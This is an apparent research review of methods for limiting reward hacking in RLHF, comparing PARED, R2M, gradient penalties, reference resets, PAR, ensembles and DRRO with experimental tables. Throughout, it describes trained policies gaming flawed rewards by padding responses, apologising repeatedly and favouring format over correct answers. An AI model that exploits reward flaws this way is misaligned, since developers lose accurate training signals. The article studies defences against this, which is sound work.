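These experiments mostly measured accuracy in maths, along with entropy and the number of theorems proved, and none measured reward hacking. The closest result to a spreading shortcut is the rise in code reasoning from 65% to over 90%, which shows that a common habit can become nearly universal even when the reward doesn't favour it.

Padding or heavy formatting might spread in the same way. A developer who saw responses growing longer could then wrongly blame the reward model. Training the same policy on random rewards, with several seeds, would help to separate the two causes.

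This drift probably matters most when the reward carries little information about which response is better. Lambert suggests that a faulty automatic test could push a policy towards whatever bias its training setup has, such as a preference for length. If a proxy reward clearly favours padding, its consistent effect is likely to far outweigh any bias from clipping.

The starting model's tendencies also affect which reward flaws it exploits. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack.

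Counteracting the bias towards likely responses could reinforce rare exploits. Giving extra reward to unusual proofs is safe when Lean rejects every invalid one, but if a flawed test accepts a rare hack, the same bonus would reward that hack more than a common correct solution.

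## Can the reward be kept accurate while the policy changes?

KL penalties and clipping slow a policy's drift, but they don't correct the reward model's errors. Other methods update the reward during training, reduce the value of very high scores, or steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores more reliably. Most of these methods reduce overoptimisation in the papers that propose them, but few do much about the first shortcuts a policy learns.

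### Updating the reward during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model on them, but every round needs more labels. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* avoids this by using demonstrations, which are example answers for the policy to imitate. Its method, PARED, trains a small classifier to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The reward for a response is

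r = ln D

where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. The classifier uses eight features: length, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a language model, and the response's mix of five topics.

A simple example shows why updating the classifier matters. Suppose 10% of demonstrations are longer than 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% of the policy's responses. Given equal numbers of each, a classifier that sees only whether a response is long would give long responses an 83% probability (10/12) of being demonstrations, and shorter ones 48% (90/188). A long response then earns 0.55 points more. If the classifier stays frozen, the policy keeps earning this bonus however often it writes long responses. If the researchers instead refit the classifier once 40% of the policy's responses are long, the probabilities become 20% for long responses and 60%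 for shorter ones, so a long response earns 1.10 points less.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. Both runs lasted 1,250 steps and had the same weak KL penalty.

| | Frozen reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Average length, last 50 steps (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores a policy response, near the end | 8% | 54% |
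| Win rate over the original Qwen model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 79.0% before reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen reward made the model much worse. By the end of training, the frozen classifier nearly always scored the policy's overlong responses above the demonstrations.

Removing length from the classifier worked about as well as updating it. Without that feature, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with an updated one. Updating is therefore most useful when developers don't know which feature the policy will exploit, but it can correct only features the classifier measures. The frozen reward did not cause comparable growth in length when training started from the original Qwen model instead of the fine-tuned one.

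In a separate diagnostic, the researchers fitted a frozen classifier using only length and the five topics. On held-out responses, its score correlated with length at 0.94 for answers written for adults and 0.92 for answers written for children. The reward therefore contained a strong length shortcut, but this diagnostic doesn't measure how a policy would respond to it.

Refitting a classifier with eight features takes very little compute. Getting the demonstrations is harder, and ordinary RLHF may not have enough of them. PARED also differs from a reward model trained on preferences, so the size of the benefit may differ for such a model.

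### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed.

R2M, a proposed remedy, uses the policy's hidden states, its internal activations as it processes a response. Among responses sorted by hand, the average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 within the hacked group and 0.75 within the normal group, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Hidden states therefore contain information that could help a reward model recognise hacking.

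R2M adds three steps to training:

1. It collects the policy's last-layer hidden states for each sampled response.
2. A small attention layer combines them with the reward model's own representation of the response, and a scoring head turns the result into a reward.
3. After each policy update, it pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. It trains the attention layer and scoring head on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model fixed.

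This method requires no new human labels and adds little computation, but it labels the new pairs using the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates apologies, an apologetic response may be labeled as the preferred one, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake.

R2M improved the final policies. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring head, without hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the policy's hidden states seem to provide useful information.

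The evidence that R2M keeps the reward accurate is weaker. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but Huang and colleagues measured this on a fixed set of preference pairs, not on responses from the trained policy. They also prove that R2M can lower an upper bound on the reward's error, though the part of the bound that grows with the policy's drift is the same with and without R2M.

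### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and try to influence where the policy settles. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a slight change in the policy would lower the score a lot. Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients during training favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect its average reward.
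2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a large difference in their proxy rewards must be an error.

The last step gives a minimum for the proxy's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts preferences than the true reward would:

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

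Here P is the probability that two sampled responses are within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. L is the fastest rate at which true quality can change with distance. If K is 2, Lδ is 0.5 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013. If there were no such pairs, this lower bound would be zero, but the proxy could still have other errors.

The argument assumes that responses vary continuously, that the policy adds Gaussian noise to an average response, and that the proxy reward is smooth. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well. It is also hard to define a distance between responses so that quality changes gradually with it, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

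Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a region can be flat and still have the wrong reward, in which case their method could encourage reward hacking. They had not seen this happen, but a reward that rises gently with length seems a plausible example, because adding one sentence changes the score only slightly.

To penalise the gradient, they compute it twice. If ℒ is the loss and φ the policy's parameters, the update is

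g = ∇ℒ(φ)

g′ = ∇ℒ(φ + εg)

φ ← φ − ηg − (ηγ/2) · (g′ − g)/ε

The learning rate is η, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small number. The difference between g′ and g is large where the loss curves sharply. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the extra computing time is small. In one maths experiment, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

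Reference resets have a similar effect without an explicit gradient penalty. Developers periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. No single penalty strength matched the resets in practice, although in theory i rounds with a penalty of strength β should lead to the same policy as one round with strength β/i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/β). On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and helped in three of the four models tested.

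Ackermann and colleagues explain this by how the gradient changes in each round. The gradient spikes after a reset and shrinks considerably only after the reward has stopped rising. As the gradient shrinks, so does the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. Resets therefore require many more training steps.

They also tested these two methods in their comparison of Qwen2.5 policies with and without a KL penalty, again measuring win rates for general instructions and accuracy for maths.

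| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, general instructions | 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, general instructions | 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, general instructions | 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI judge, maths | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| AI judge, maths | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
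| Automatic check, maths | 0.5 billion | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Automatic check, maths | 1.5 billion | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its largest gains came with the AI judge. In repeats of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with other reward models, the penalty's advantage was larger with weaker reward models, but resets did slightly better than the penalty with the strongest one. These results are better evidence for the method than the theory is, although the policies were small.

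### Making high scores count for less

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that a reward model can become unreliable above a certain score. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, and under several methods its win rate began to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6.0. That threshold applies only to their reward model, because the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward depends on how the reward model was trained.

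Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt and trains on

σ(r − r_ref)

The reward is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the new response to the one it is compared with. Increasing the new response's lead in score from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, but increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011. The policy therefore gains little from widening a lead that is already large.

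The table shows length-controlled win rates over the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The first column gives results for the policy after one pass over the training prompts, and the second for the checkpoint with the highest win rate on test prompts.

| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Scores rescaled between a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
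| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the collapse but did not produce a better policy than stopping ordinary PPO at the right time. Fu and colleagues say it only delays reward hacking, which gives developers more time to stop training. They got a similar benefit from a stronger KL penalty or a simple cap on the reward. This suggests that PAR mainly limits how far the policy optimizes the proxy, and does not make the proxy's ranking of responses more accurate.

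PAR adds little computation, because one scored reference response per prompt is enough. It may be less useful with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so enlarges small reward differences again. Fu and colleagues found that PAR improved GRPO only slightly, and that GRPO showed no clear reward hacking in their setup even without PAR.

### Ensembles and worst-case rewards

An earlier approach was to train several reward models and average their scores, sometimes subtracting a penalty when the scores disagreed. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily learn the same shortcut. If five models all overrate a padded answer by 0.41 points, the average is also 0.41 points too high, and no penalty applies because their scores agree.

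Ensembles require a lot of compute because developers must train several reward models and usually run all of them on every response. A variant called WARM averages the models' weights to produce a single reward model. Fu and colleagues averaged five reward models this way, and the resulting model prevented a collapse during the first pass over the training prompts but not during a second.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces DRRO, a method that allows for errors in the reward without training more models. DRRO assumes that the errors across all possible responses to a prompt add up to at most δ points. A standard robust method maximises the policy's worst-case reward, whereas DRRO minimises its worst-case regret, which is the difference between the reward the policy earns and the most it could have earned if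 developers had known the true reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 2. The standard method gives each response a probability of one third, regardless of their ranking. DRRO gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. DRRO concentrates probability on the highest-scoring response as δ shrinks and spreads it more evenly as δ grows.

DRRO provably does at least as well as the standard method when the proxy ranks every response correctly. This assumption fails when the proxy ranks a padded answer above a better one. DRRO would then still choose the padded answer most often, but would keep some probability on the better one.

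A language model has far too many possible responses for this calculation, so the practical version adds a bonus to sampled responses that have a high proxy reward but a low probability. It also increases δ as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grows. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method, using a larger reward model as the gold standard.

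| Method | Highest gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Standard worst-case method | 0.79 |

In this comparison, ensembles did worse than ordinary training. DRRO raised the peak gold reward, but the gold reward could still fall if the policy drifted too far. DRRO needs almost no extra computation during training, but the researchers used a stronger reward model to choose the initial δ and tune the other settings. A developer who has such a model may do better to train on it directly, if it is fast enough.

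### Do these methods act early enough?

PARED responds soonest to a shortcut that the policy has begun to use. It starts refitting its classifier after five warm-up steps and gives half the training weight to recent responses and their matching demonstrations. But the first classifier can still reward length, and PARED can correct this only once the policy's responses become longer.

R2M makes little use of the policy's hidden states at first. The weight on the reward model's original representation starts at 100% and falls along a cosine curve. A tenth of the way through training, the part that includes hidden states has a weight of 2.4%. That weight reaches its maximum, either 30% or 40%, more than a third of the way through. The scoring head changes from the start, but it learns from the reward model's own rankings.

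The gradient penalty applies from the first update, and some evidence suggests that it reduces the policy's focus on rewards that are easy to earn. In one maths experiment, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy could earn points for the correct format as well as for correct answers. Without the penalty, it focused too much on format. With the penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but answered more questions correctly.

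On harder maths problems, however, the benefit of the gradient penalty came later in training. At step 250, accuracy on the most difficult group was almost the same with the penalty (15.4%) as without it (15.2%). By step 1,000, it had risen to 16.2% with the penalty and fallen to 14.3% without it. Reference resets should also help mainly later in training, since the gradient shrinks only after the reward has stopped rising.

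PAR encourages fast learning at the start, when Fu and colleagues consider optimisation safer. Its reward is steepest when a response scores the same as the reference, so a shortcut that adds a fraction of a point still receives nearly the maximum incentive. This design is reasonable if the main danger is extreme scores, but it doesn't help against early padding.

DRRO starts with a fixed allowance for errors and increases it as the policy drifts. Common shortcuts require less drift than rare exploits, so the allowance would grow less for padding than for an exploit the starting model rarely used. An ensemble of reward models counters errors from the first step, but only those the models don't share.

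Developers can also correct the reward model during its own training, before policy training starts, for example by penalising the correlation between its scores and response length. But they need to know which shortcut to look for.
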